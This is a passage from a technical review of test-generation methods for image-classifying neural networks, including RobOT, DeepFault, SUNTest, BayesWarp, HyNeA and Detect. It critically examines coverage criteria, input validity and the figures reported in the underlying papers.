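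Wang and co-workers partly disagree. When they ranked ordinary test images, distance-based surprise coverage found errors earlier than the uncertainty scores did. Which method works better may depend on the network and on how a tester turns coverage into a ranking. Ranking single inputs also serves a different purpose from measuring coverage. The hundred most uncertain images may all reveal the same fault, and they can't include an error that the network makes with great confidence.

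### Coverage as a measure of breadth

The critics mostly tested whether coverage rises with the number of errors. Defenders of coverage can reply that it is meant to measure how broadly a test set exercises the network, not to count errors. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2018), who proposed the *DeepGauge* criteria, argued that outputs alone are a poor basis for judging tests, because the judgment then depends entirely on how representative the test data are. A network may resist every attack the tester knows and still fail against a new one.

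The reply is a fair criticism of some of the experiments. A set of 1,000 adversarial versions of the same image probably reveals very few faults, so it should score low on a good measure of breadth. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Harel-Canada and colleagues, such a set would count as excellent.

Some evidence also links coverage to variety. In the experiments with Adapt, generators that reached higher coverage found a larger number of different wrong answers. Guo and colleagues report that a later version of the study by Chen and colleagues varied the number of classes in test sets of equal size. Neuron coverage and KMNC rose with the number of classes, especially when there were few classes, while surprise coverage and NBC barely changed.

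So the criteria that respond to variety differ from those that respond to errors. Wang and co-workers came to a similar conclusion and found that the earlier criteria do not reliably respond to both.

The results of Aghababaeyan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the reply, because the study counted distinct faults, and a broad test set should find more of them. The more diverse sets did find more faults but did not have higher coverage, whereas in conventional software more varied tests tend to raise code coverage. If a criterion doesn't rise when the inputs become more varied, it isn't measuring the kind of breadth that helps a tester find faults.

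Harel-Canada and colleagues found that trying to activate more neurons often made the network's answers less varied, which also counts against the reply. All of this evidence comes from images, driving and speech, and researchers tried coverage on large language models only later.

The argument about unknown attacks remains largely untested. To test it, researchers could build test sets of equal size but different coverage, leave one kind of failure out of all of them, such as errors in fog, and retrain a copy of the network on each set. If coverage measures useful breadth, the copies trained on the high-coverage sets should make fewer errors in fog. Dong and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared gains in coverage with gains in general robustness and found no relation.

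## Test generators steered by the loss gradient, 2019 to 2026

In the replication by Yang and colleagues, attacks such as PGD exposed more errors than coverage-guided fuzzers. But PGD provides no criteria for which tests to keep or when to stop testing. Several tools are designed to provide such criteria without counting active neurons. Some follow the loss gradient, while others use the network's past mistakes to choose which neurons to target, or use gradients only to choose where in an image to search.

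### RobOT's first-order loss

In their 2021 paper *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues argued that a test is valuable if retraining on it makes the network more robust. They defined robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples made from a validation set.

Adversarial training works best with high-loss examples, so the loss itself is an obvious measure of a test's value. It is hard to compare between seeds, however, because a high loss is much easier to reach from some seeds than from others. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how close a test is to the highest loss within its own perturbation budget. They call this the first-order loss, or FOL:

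$$\mathrm{FOL}(x^t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\,\big\langle x - x^t,\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big\rangle$$

$\mathcal{X}$ contains every input within the budget around the seed $x_0$, and the angle brackets multiply two lists feature by feature and add up the products. FOL estimates how much further the loss could rise if the gradient stayed as it is at the test $x^t$. (The formula in the paper has the network's output $f$ in place of the loss $J$, but the text makes clear that the loss is meant.) If no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, the maximum is

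$$\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1 - \big\langle x^t - x_0,\; \nabla_x J \big\rangle$$

For the earlier four-feature classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and PGD steps of 0.1, FOL falls from 0.28 at the seed to 0.21, 0.09 and finally 0, while the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.75. At the last point, every feature has moved as far as $\epsilon$ allows in the direction that increases the loss, so the search can't increase it further.

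A low FOL does not always mean a high loss. When a network classifies an input correctly and with near certainty, the gradient almost vanishes, so FOL is close to 0 even though the loss is near its minimum. FOL is therefore more reliable for comparing tests that already fail.

For budgets that limit the straight-line distance from the seed, Wang and colleagues derive a simpler formula, $\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2$. This looks like a mistake. The budget limits the input's distance from the seed, but their proof lets the input move by $\epsilon$ from the test, which makes the second term disappear. With a straight-line budget of 0.25 in the example, the simpler formula gives 0.18 at the seed. At the worst allowed input it gives 0.26, but the correct value there is 0.

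### How RobOT selects tests, generates them and stops

RobOT can select tests for retraining from a large pool in two ways. The K-multisection strategy (KM-ST) divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and picks the same number of tests at random from each. The bi-end strategy (BE-ST) takes half of its tests from the top of the FOL ranking and half from the bottom, because earlier research had suggested mixing strong and weak adversarial examples in training. Both strategies include tests with high and low FOL values, so they should still work where the simpler formula ranks tests in reverse order.

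RobOT's generator, FOL-Fuzz, tries to increase

$$\sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) \;-\; P(c_1) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{FOL}(x')$$

where $P(c_1)$ is the probability of the original answer and the other $P(c_i)$ belong to the next most likely classes. This is DLFuzz's objective with FOL in place of the neuron activations. FOL-Fuzz multiplies each step by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 to avoid repeating the same change. It continues from an altered input if its FOL is the highest so far or lies below a tiny threshold, and saves the input as a test if the network's answer has also changed.

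The full procedure generates tests, adds them to the training data, retrains the network and measures its robustness. It repeats these steps until robustness reaches the user's chosen level or the testing budget runs out. The user also sets how much accuracy on ordinary inputs the network may lose. Unlike any coverage target, the robustness target is based on the network's behaviour, but only under the attacks used to build the validation set, so a network could meet the target for FGSM and PGD and still fail on foggy images.

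### Robustness after retraining

Wang and colleagues tested the selection strategies on four image networks. They built pools of tests with FGSM and PGD, and separate pools with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Adapt, then retrained each network on 1 to 10% of a pool. They compared the strategies with DeepGini, which picks the tests that the network is least certain about. Each method selected the same number of tests for retraining.

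RobOT reportedly increased robustness by 67.02%, which is 50.65% more than DeepGini did. This lead must be relative, because for one pool it was 84.62%, and a lead of that many percentage points would leave DeepGini with almost no improvement. If the 67.02% and 50.65% figures come from the same comparison, DeepGini gained about 44 points.

DeepGini tends to leave out the high-loss tests that help most in adversarial training, because it gives a test a low score whenever the network assigns one class a high probability, even if that class is wrong. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6, but DeepGini's score is only 0.02. A test with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 gets the maximum score of 0.5, although its loss is only 0.69.

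The size of the gain is less certain. Wang and colleagues' definition of robustness requires a new attack on each retrained network, but they describe preparing one set of adversarial images for each dataset and measuring every network's accuracy on it. A retrained network may have learned to handle those images and still be vulnerable to new ones computed from its own gradients.

RobOT also used tests from the coverage-guided tools to evaluate the networks retrained on attack images. Networks retrained with BE-ST classified 50% of DeepXplore's tests correctly on average, compared with 37% for those retrained with DeepGini. On Cifar-10 the figures were 25% and 13%. RobOT kept its lead on these tests, but much of the robustness did not carry over to them.

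The comparison of generators gave each tool the same running time. After 20 minutes, the results were as follows.

| Dataset | Failing tests, FOL-Fuzz | Failing tests, Adapt | Robustness, FOL-Fuzz | Robustness, Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| Cifar-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

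Adapt found more failures than FOL-Fuzz on every dataset but improved the networks less, so choosing a tool by failure count would have led to the wrong choice for improving them. Wang and colleagues observed that Adapt often produces many tests around the same seed, but their study did not estimate the number of distinct faults. Part of FOL-Fuzz's lead may arise because it directly lowers the probability of the original answer, and the attacks used to measure robustness do much the same. Running FOL-Fuzz with $\lambda = 0$, or plain PGD for 20 minutes, would show how much the FOL term contributes.

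*GradFuzz* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuzzer that searches for adversarial examples using coverage of gradient vectors instead of neuron activations. An input's gradient shows which changes would alter the network's output, so inputs with different gradients may be vulnerable in different ways. As with newly active neurons, however, a new gradient vector does not necessarily indicate a new fault.

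### DeepFault and the neurons behind past errors

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, borrowed a debugging method called spectrum-based fault localization. For conventional software, it ranks lines of code by how often failing tests run them and passing tests do not. DeepFault does the same with neurons. For each hidden neuron it counts the tests on which the neuron was active and the network was wrong ($a_f$) or right ($a_s$), and those on which the neuron was inactive and the network was wrong ($n_f$) or right ($n_s$). These four counts are the neuron's hit spectrum. Three formulas turn them into a suspiciousness score:

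$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\frac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}}{\frac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}+\frac{a_s}{a_s+n_s}} \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f+n_f)(a_f+a_s)}} \qquad D^* = \frac{a_f^3}{a_s+n_f}$$

Suppose a network gets 90 tests right and 10 wrong. Three neurons might score like this:

| Neuron | Active on wrong answers | Active on right answers | Tarantula | Ochiai | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 38.4 |
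| B | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8.9 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

All three formulas rank A above B, which is active on nearly everything. Tarantula ranks C first based on a single error, while the others require more evidence.

DeepFault then takes the $k$ most suspicious neurons, averages the gradients of their activations with respect to each pixel, and changes a correctly classified image in that direction by at most 10% of the pixel range. This step does not use the loss. The experiments used networks with leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small gradient even when their input is negative, so DeepFault avoided the zero gradients that hampered DeepXplore.

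On three MNIST networks with $k = 10$, accuracy on the new images fell to between 13% and 40%, compared with 75% to 87% when DeepFault targeted randomly chosen neurons. The results on Cifar-10 were mixed. On one network, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula and 16% with Ochiai, compared with 79% for random neurons, but $D^*$ did worse than random selection, leaving accuracy at 90%. On another network, none of the images made with $D^*$ caused an error.

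The experiment by Eniser and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the suspicious neurons have badly trained weights. They ranked neurons separately for each class, and a neuron that is active mainly when the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9 may be a good detector of 9s. Increasing its activation will make the network misclassify more 4s as 9s even if the neuron's weights need no repair. Retraining only the suspicious neurons and checking whether errors fell would have been a better test.

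The DeepFault study measured failures but did not estimate the number of distinct faults or include a retraining experiment. It compared DeepFault only with a random choice of neurons, under the same limit on changes to the image. It omitted the obvious comparison with FGSM at that limit, which matters because FGSM needs one gradient per image, while DeepFault took about 1 second per MNIST image and 24 seconds per Cifar-10 image.

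Rashedi and Schupp, in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025), made DeepFault much faster. They cut the network off at a chosen layer, rank only the neurons in that layer, and compute all its hit spectra at once, so gradients pass through only part of the network. Their version took 1.06 seconds to make 9,000 images for a small digit classifier, compared with 322 seconds for an updated DeepFault and 1.68 seconds for FGSM. On two larger networks, it used a third of FGSM's memory but took about 550 seconds, compared with 100 for FGSM.

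A smaller sub-model also produces weaker tests. For MobileNet-V3, the new images made the network answer with a chosen target class in 60% of cases when the sub-model held 36% of the parameters, and in 7% when it held 0.02%. The way the algorithm selects neurons may lower these rates. It is supposed to find neurons that favour the target class, but it counts errors in which the network assigns images of that class to another class.

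Rashedi and Schupp compared the methods' running time and memory use for the same number of images, not how many failures each method found in the same time. Some of the results they counted as successes are also not failures of the network. After ten steps, some digits were hardly recognisable and resembled a 0, the target class, so the network was arguably right to classify them as 0.

### SUNTest and erroneous decision patterns

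In *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025), Guo, Tao and colleagues also look for suspicious neurons, to capture what they call erroneous decision patterns the network learned during training. Their tool, SUNTest, builds the hit spectra from training inputs. It sets each activation threshold from the distribution of neuron outputs, whereas DeepFault uses a fixed threshold.

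SUNTest generates tests by transforming images rather than following a gradient. Guo and colleagues argue that gradient-guided tools tend to produce nearly identical tests when gradients are small. SUNTest scores each mutant by how much it raises the suspicious neurons' outputs and how much variety it adds, and keeps those that improve the score. It uses earlier results to choose the next transformation, picking the one most likely to reveal a new type of error.

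In experiments with eight networks, SUNTest found up to 310.5 more errors than other generators, and between 29.2 and 80.9 more error types. Retraining on its tests improved accuracy by up to 8.04% more than retraining on theirs. The paper calls any wrong output a fault, so its "number of detected faults" is the number of what this report calls failures. The number of error types is more informative.

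### A separate step size for each feature

Zhang and Sui built their batch fuzzer because earlier ones process one input at a time and change every feature by the same amount. Each specification given to the fuzzer contains an image, lower and upper bounds for every feature, and the answer that should hold for all inputs within those bounds. They tested the version described earlier, in which each feature moves by a share $s$ of its own range, and a uniform version, in which every feature moves by $s$ times the average range. Each time the fuzzer returns to the same seed, $s$ grows, starting at 0.1 and rising to 0.19 and then 0.27.

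Half of the mutations use FGSM or PGD. In these, the bounds set the size of each step, and the gradient determines only its sign. The other half are random changes or pushes towards the bounds.

The per-dimension step solves the problem of units raised earlier. Suppose three features range from 0 to 1 and the fourth, a length in kilometres, ranges from 0 to 0.001. With $s = 0.1$, the uniform step is 0.075, or 75 times the fourth feature's range, so each step moves that feature to one of its bounds. The per-dimension step for that feature is 0.0001.

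This idea had little chance to help in the experiments because they used only images, whose pixels mostly have similar ranges. The per-dimension version found 2 to 3% more violations than the uniform one on traffic signs and CIFAR-100 and 9% more on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. On TinyImageNet, it found 38% more with $s = 0.05$ but 16% fewer with $s = 0.3$. Data whose dimensions differ in scale, such as sensor readings, would test the idea better.

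The gains were much larger against a one-at-a-time fuzzer. Zhang and Sui wrote this baseline themselves because DeepHunter has no official open-source version, and they left out TensorFuzz as unmaintained. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the proposed fuzzer would perform against existing coverage-guided tools. On traffic signs, both fuzzers reached 100% neuron coverage.

The time limits favoured the baseline, which got 60 seconds for each specification, while the new fuzzer got 60 seconds for all of a network's specifications together. On CIFAR-100 the baseline had over three hours and the fuzzer's batch version had two minutes, but the batch version still found 61,527 violations, compared with 14,562 for the baseline. The paper's figures for traffic signs are inconsistent. The main results list 19,229 violations for the baseline, but the reported lead after an hour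 implies about 40,600, which would cut the new fuzzer's advantage from nearly fourfold to less than twofold.

Processing many inputs together cannot fully explain the batch version's advantage over the baseline. The reported speeds imply that about 97% of the inputs the batch version generated on CIFAR-100 were violations, compared with about 8% for the baseline. The baseline also used a fixed step of 0.01, so the experiment changed the step size and the batch size together. The reported times to the first violation are also doubtful. The baseline's time is just over 60 seconds on all three datasets, even though about 8% of its CIFAR-100 inputs were violations. The program probably recorded the baseline's violations only at the end of each 60-second run.

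### BayesWarp

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, use gradients only to decide where to change an image. Their tool, BayesWarp, computes a saliency map, keeps the top 10% of pixels and draws boxes around them, which may cover up to 60% of the image. It then divides this region into a coarse grid and searches for the best brightness change in each cell. The grid has 16 cells for ImageNet and four for Cifar-10, but only one for MNIST, so the search on MNIST is over a single number, apart from some random noise.

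The search method is Bayesian optimisation. From the changes tried so far, a statistical model predicts how well an untried change would do and how uncertain that prediction is. BayesWarp samples 32 candidates and tries the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty, so it sometimes explores changes it knows little about. The quantity it tries to increase is

$$\lambda\,P_{\text{target}} - (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{original}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{original}}}$$

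Duan and colleagues present $\lambda$ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original answer to strengthening the target. But substituting $\lambda$ into the formula reduces it to $P_{\text{target}} - P_{\text{original}}$, the unweighted difference between the two probabilities.

They compared BayesWarp with Adapt, SUNTest and NSGen, giving every tool the same 100 seeds and 10,000 mutations per seed. Not every rival ran on every dataset. NSGen is a fuzzer guided by neuron behaviour. Huang, Sun and colleagues developed it in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, partly because some coverage criteria reach 100% after a few tests. The table shows failures, rounded to the nearest ten, for the BayesWarp variant that averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image.

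| Network | BayesWarp | Adapt | SUNTest | NSGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 3,190 | 1,820 | 1,290 | – |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 3,830 | 1,540 | 1,650 | – |
| VGG-16, Cifar-10 | 4,750 | – | 2,090 | 4,120 |
| ResNet-18, Cifar-10 | 5,260 | – | 1,980 | 4,090 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 5,750 | 3,940 | – | 4,630 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5,600 | 2,840 | – | 4,390 |

The methods made the same number of mutations but took different amounts of time. On ResNet-50, multiplying the number of failures by the reported time per failure gives about 3.1 hours for BayesWarp, 2.3 for NSGen and 1.7 for Adapt. NSGen was slightly faster per failure than BayesWarp on that network, but BayesWarp was faster on most of the others.

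On all six networks, BayesWarp's tests had lower neuron coverage than its rivals' but higher top-k coverage. On ResNet-50, for example, neuron coverage was 30% for BayesWarp, 38% for Adapt and 41% for NSGen. A tester who used coverage to choose among these tools would therefore pick BayesWarp by top-k coverage but rank it last by neuron coverage.

Duan and colleagues also measured accuracy after retraining on 1,000 failures from each tool, spread as evenly as possible over seeds and wrong classes. Retraining on BayesWarp's failures improved accuracy on ordinary test images the most. This is better evidence of test quality than the failure counts because it compares equal numbers of tests.

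The evidence for the Bayesian search itself is hard to accept as it stands. Replacing it with random sampling cut the number of failures on each of the six networks to 5.0% of the original figure, accurate to the last published decimal. Failures fell from 3,190.4 to 159.5 on LeNet-4, for instance, and from 5,754.1 to 287.7 on VGG-19. Averages of separate runs on six different networks would not normally agree so closely, and the paper does not explain why they do.

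### Many copies of one weakness

A generator that follows a gradient tends to repeat itself, because a direction that makes the network fail usually works again a little further along. The fuzzer of Zhang and Sui makes this worse by returning violating inputs to the queue with ten times the priority of inputs that only raise coverage. On traffic signs, it reported 75,208 violations from about 45 images, or roughly 1,700 per image. It discards only exact duplicates, so two violating images that differ in a single pixel both count. The number of specifications with at least one violation would have been more useful.

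Guo and colleagues make this objection themselves, saying it is misleading to judge a test set by its number of errors when many may be of the same type. To address this, SUNTest rewards variety during the search. BayesWarp first mutates an image toward the most likely wrong class, then after a fixed number of attempts returns to the original image and aims for the next class. The failures it found on VGG-19 covered 799 wrong classes. RobOT relies on random step sizes and on selecting tests across a range of FOL values for variety, and Wang and colleagues used retraining to judge whether the tests were useful.

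The number of distinct wrong classes is only a rough measure of the number of distinct faults. A network might misclassify a dog as a cat because of fog in one image and an unusual pose in another, so two weaknesses lead to the same wrong class. A network that is too sensitive to dark patches may produce a dozen different wrong classes for that one reason. BayesWarp's method also guarantees some variety by this measure, since it targets each wrong class in turn.

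The improvement from retraining is harder to inflate with near-copies of one failure, because they should teach a network little about other failures. But this measure can also mislead if the images used to evaluate the retrained network come from the same kind of attack as the tests. The clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues could help. A tester could run RobOT, SUNTest and BayesWarp for the same time on the same seeds, cluster all the failures together, and count how many clusters each tool reached.

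## Whether the generated inputs are real failures, 2021 to 2026

A test generator reports a failure when the network's answer differs from the label the generator assumes. This report can be wrong because the altered image no longer belongs to the task, so no answer would be right. It can also be wrong because the image still belongs to the task but now shows something else, like Rashedi and Schupp's digits that had come to resemble a 0, so the network may have answered correctly.

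Conventional programs often check for invalid input. A square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car still outputs an animal label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) therefore define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. A heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unrealistic and still be valid.

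### Tests outside the training distribution

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured validity automatically with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. A VAE trained on handwritten digits reconstructs digits well and most other images badly. Dola and colleagues call a test invalid if its reconstruction probability, which measures how well the decoder reproduces it, is below a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated the original dataset from a second one used as examples of invalid inputs (clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN). The check wrongly rejected 0.3% of ordinary MNIST test images and 2.4% of SVHN ones.

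They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that adapts symbolic execution from conventional software testing, on four networks for each dataset. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid, but the share varied widely. When DeepXplore imitated an object in front of the camera, over 90% of its MNIST tests were invalid, but when it changed several small patches, under 1% were. When it changed the brightness, 94% of its tests were invalid on LeNet-1 and under 1% on LeNet-4. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid.

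Neuron coverage did not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests activated 69.2% of the neurons, and its first 100 invalid tests activated 67.3%. Combining the two sets raised coverage to 80.8%, so a tester who wants higher coverage has a reason to keep invalid tests. This fits the finding of Harel-Canada and colleagues that higher coverage often went with less natural images. However, another 100 valid tests might also have raised coverage.

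Across all eight networks and four coverage criteria, DeepXplore's invalid tests covered at least as much as its valid tests in 27 of 32 comparisons. The same was true of DLFuzz's tests in 11 of 32. The valid and invalid sets differed in size, so these counts are only a rough guide. Dola and colleagues report 72% overall, but that includes DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare with.

The 42% depends as much on the model used to check the tests as on the tools that generated them. The VAE rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests on any network, but PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly, rejected all of them.

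They also added validity to DeepXplore's search. The new objective is

$$\mathrm{obj}_{\text{DeepXplore}}(x) + \lambda\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the reconstruction probability, and the program keeps a test only if $p(x)$ is above the threshold. From 200 seeds for LeNet-1, this produced 29 valid tests, compared with one from the original DeepXplore. On the four SVHN networks the gain was smaller, about 1.6 times as many. The same VAE guided the search and judged the result, however. A gradient search can find images that a VAE wrongly accepts, just as it finds images that a classifier gets wrong, so someone should have looked at the tests.

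### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepXplore and DLFuzz with three generators that don't edit pixels directly, and asked people to judge the generated inputs. Sinvad adds random values to an image's latent representation, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generative model's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

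Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, starting from the class "5" for MNIST and SVHN and "pizza" for ImageNet. The 220 crowd workers said which class each image showed, or that it showed none. Two workers judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images whose validity the two disagreed about. The table gives the percentage of images that were valid and, in brackets, the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

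| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 (92) | 77 (79) | 90 (94) |
| DLFuzz | 100 (99) | 96 (50) | 100 (95) |
| Sinvad | 100 (58) | 90 (9) | 60 (83) |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 (54) | 81 (46) | 100 (100) |
| DeepJanus | 100 (93) | 61 (9) | – |

Sinvad generated images that looked like house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Multiplying that figure by the percentage of images that were valid shows that about 8% of its reported failures were real. A tester who counted every misclassification would have overstated the number of real failures twelvefold, and retraining on the assumed labels would have trained the network to classify other digits, such as 1, as 5.

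Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad goes wrong because it lets the generative model's internal values leave the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations keeps them within that range, but about half of its inputs on both digit datasets also lost their original labels. The goal of the search may be a more general cause, because an easy way to make a network output "1" when searching latent space is to generate an image of a 1.

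Pixel changes rarely turn one digit into another, but they can make the image unrecognizable. DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some seed images almost completely white or black. DLFuzz avoided this by making very small changes, but Riccio and Tonella doubt that such noise occurs outside an attack or a camera malfunction. They consider these tests more relevant to security than to ordinary use.

The validity figures are probably somewhat high because images on which the workers disagreed don't count against the tools, even though a person could hardly label such images with confidence. The workers disagreed on about a quarter to a third of each tool's SVHN images and on half of Sinvad's ImageNet images.

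### Automatic checks compared with people

The same experiment tested two automatic validators, the VAE check of Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but sets its threshold from the training data alone. Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases. A program that accepted every image would have agreed more often, because people considered nearly 90% of the images valid, so 78% is not the good match that the paper calls it.

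On MNIST, neither validator rejected any invalid images. Dola and colleagues' validator accepted all 19 digits that were unreadable to people and rejected 138 readable ones. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint background noise that a person ignores is enough to make an image unusual for a VAE. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including patchworks of texture in which people saw no object. The VAEs had learned so many small visual details from ImageNet's varied photographs that they could reconstruct almost anything.

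These results also suggest that the 42% figure is too high if an input counts as valid when people recognise it. In this experiment, the check accepted 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, while people accepted every image on which they agreed. Neither validator tests whether the label has changed, which was the larger problem with the house-number images.

### Following the gradient in latent space

Later tools kept the latent space, because it allows larger and more natural changes than pixel noise, and tried to control the search better. Some of them follow the gradient. If a decoder $D$ turns a latent list $z$ into the image $x = D(z)$, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$:

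$$\nabla_z J = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right)^{\mathsf{T}} \nabla_x J$$

The factor $\nabla_x J$ is the usual input gradient. The other factor converts it into changes the decoder can make, so the pixels change together in ways the decoder learned from real images.

Suppose a decoder with two latent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, generates the inputs of the earlier four-feature classifier as $(0.6 + z_1,\; 0.2 + z_1,\; 0.4 + z_2,\; 0.9 + z_2)$. Features 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, and so do features 3 and 4. The derivatives of the loss at the seed are −0.312 for $z_1$ and −0.187 for $z_2$, so the search lowers both to increase the loss. No feature can go below 0, so the search can go only as far as $(0.4, 0, 0, 0.5)$, where the logit is 0.35 and the classifier's answer is still right.

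FGSM made this classifier fail by lowering feature 1 while raising feature 2. If the two features always move together in the world, that failure could never occur, and the latent search correctly excluded it. If exceptions exist and the decoder failed to learn them, the search missed a real failure.

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, use a conditional VAE, which receives the class as well as the latent list. A tester can ask it for a stop sign and let the latent numbers determine how the sign looks. The method has three steps:

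1. Train the conditional VAE on the dataset.
2. Compute adversarial examples in its latent space, so that the search changes latent numbers instead of pixels.
3. Cluster the difficult tests by their latent representations. Each cluster marks a region where the network may have a defect, for a person to investigate.

Speth and colleagues' method found failing tests for every class of MNIST and of the German traffic signs, up to 75 times as many as random sampling of the latent space. This is good evidence for following the gradient, but it doesn't show that the images kept their labels, which depends on how faithfully the decoder generates images of the class it is given. They also put faults into a network and detected them with the method. This is a more direct test than counting failures, because they knew which faults were there.

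### HyNeA: adapting a diffusion model for each test

VAEs draw digits and traffic signs adequately but struggle with detailed photographs. Diffusion models do much better. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use one in their tool HyNeA, which creates each test as follows:

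1. Generate an image $X_0$ from noise, for example of a pizza, and check that the tested network recognises it.
2. Attach a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model to the original, whose weights stay fixed. The connections start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect.
3. Feed the tested network's prediction into the copy as a control signal and generate the image $X'$.
4. Compute a loss from the new image and the tested network's answer to it.
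5. Backpropagate this loss through the tested network and all the noise-removal steps, and adjust the weights of the copy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network's answer changes.

For a classifier and a chosen wrong class $t$, the loss to minimise is

$$\lVert X' - X_0 \rVert \;-\; \ln p_t(X')$$

The first term measures how far the pixels have moved from the original image, and $p_t$ is the probability that the tested network gives to class $t$. The objective resembles the one Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, but the search changes the weights of the copy instead of changing pixels directly. HyNeA needs no examples of earlier failures, but it needs a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass through the entire generation process.

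On ImageNet, HyNeA ran the tested network 17 to 25 times per test on average. Mimicry, which mixes the latent representations of two images without using gradients, needed about 2,500 runs. The difference in time was smaller because each HyNeA step is slow. A test took 64 to 98 seconds, compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry. On photographs of faces, HyNeA was four times slower than Mimicry, which used a much smaller generator there.

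HyNeA changed the network's answer in every ImageNet test, but its loss doesn't check whether the true label still applies. When Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the original object was still there, HyNeA scored only 0.79. Mimicry scored 0.29, and GIFTbench, which adds random changes to a diffusion model's latent representation, scored 0.46. Twenty people rated only 20 images from HyNeA and four from GIFTbench, and agreement between raters was only fair. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to believe, but the exact figures could easily change with other images.

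The 100% rate for faces is harder to interpret because Weissl and colleagues did not ask people whether the generated faces still matched their original labels. They explain that HyNeA can make an attribute such as glasses appear or disappear. If glasses appear and the network then reports glasses, its answer has changed but is correct.

### Detect: one attribute at a time

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, deal with changed labels by first finding out what each change does. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal "style channels" (9,088 in the version they describe). Many channels control a single visible attribute, such as glasses, eyebrow shape or lighting. If $G(s)$ is the image that StyleGAN draws from the channel values $s$, and $F_t$ is the tested network's logit for class $t$, Detect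 computes

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t(G(s))}{\partial s_i}$$

It averages this over ten slightly noisy copies of $s$ and keeps the channels with the largest values. It then changes one channel at a time, in the direction that weakens the current answer, and records which changes shift the logit by more than 40%.

Detect then gives a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, the image before and after the change and a map of the difference. For a glasses detector, the model checks whether the change affected the glasses. If only the eyebrows changed, the correct answer is the same as before, and Detect records that the network relies on an irrelevant feature. If the glasses changed, Detect adjusts the channel until the network's answer is close to flipping, and the vision-language model gives the image a new label.

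Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors with almost the same accuracy, a ResNet50 (99.70%) and a vision transformer (99.17%). Among the images in which a frequently influential channel had shifted the logit, the change was irrelevant to glasses in 21% for the ResNet50 and 67% for the transformer. A logit can drop by 40% without the answer changing, so most of these images need not be failures and are better understood as warnings about what the network relies on.

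The attributes are also not fully separate. Changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows, and Detect ignores such side effects when the main change is relevant. The tool is supposed to classify each channel as either relevant or irrelevant by majority vote. But for the ResNet50, the published counts of relevant and irrelevant channels add up to 104, although only 94 channels were selected, so some channels must have been counted as both.

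Detect takes about 1.3 seconds per glasses test, compared with 97 for Mimicry. Chen and colleagues also retrained the ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of original and generated images. Its accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

### XMutant: using heatmaps to reshape a digit

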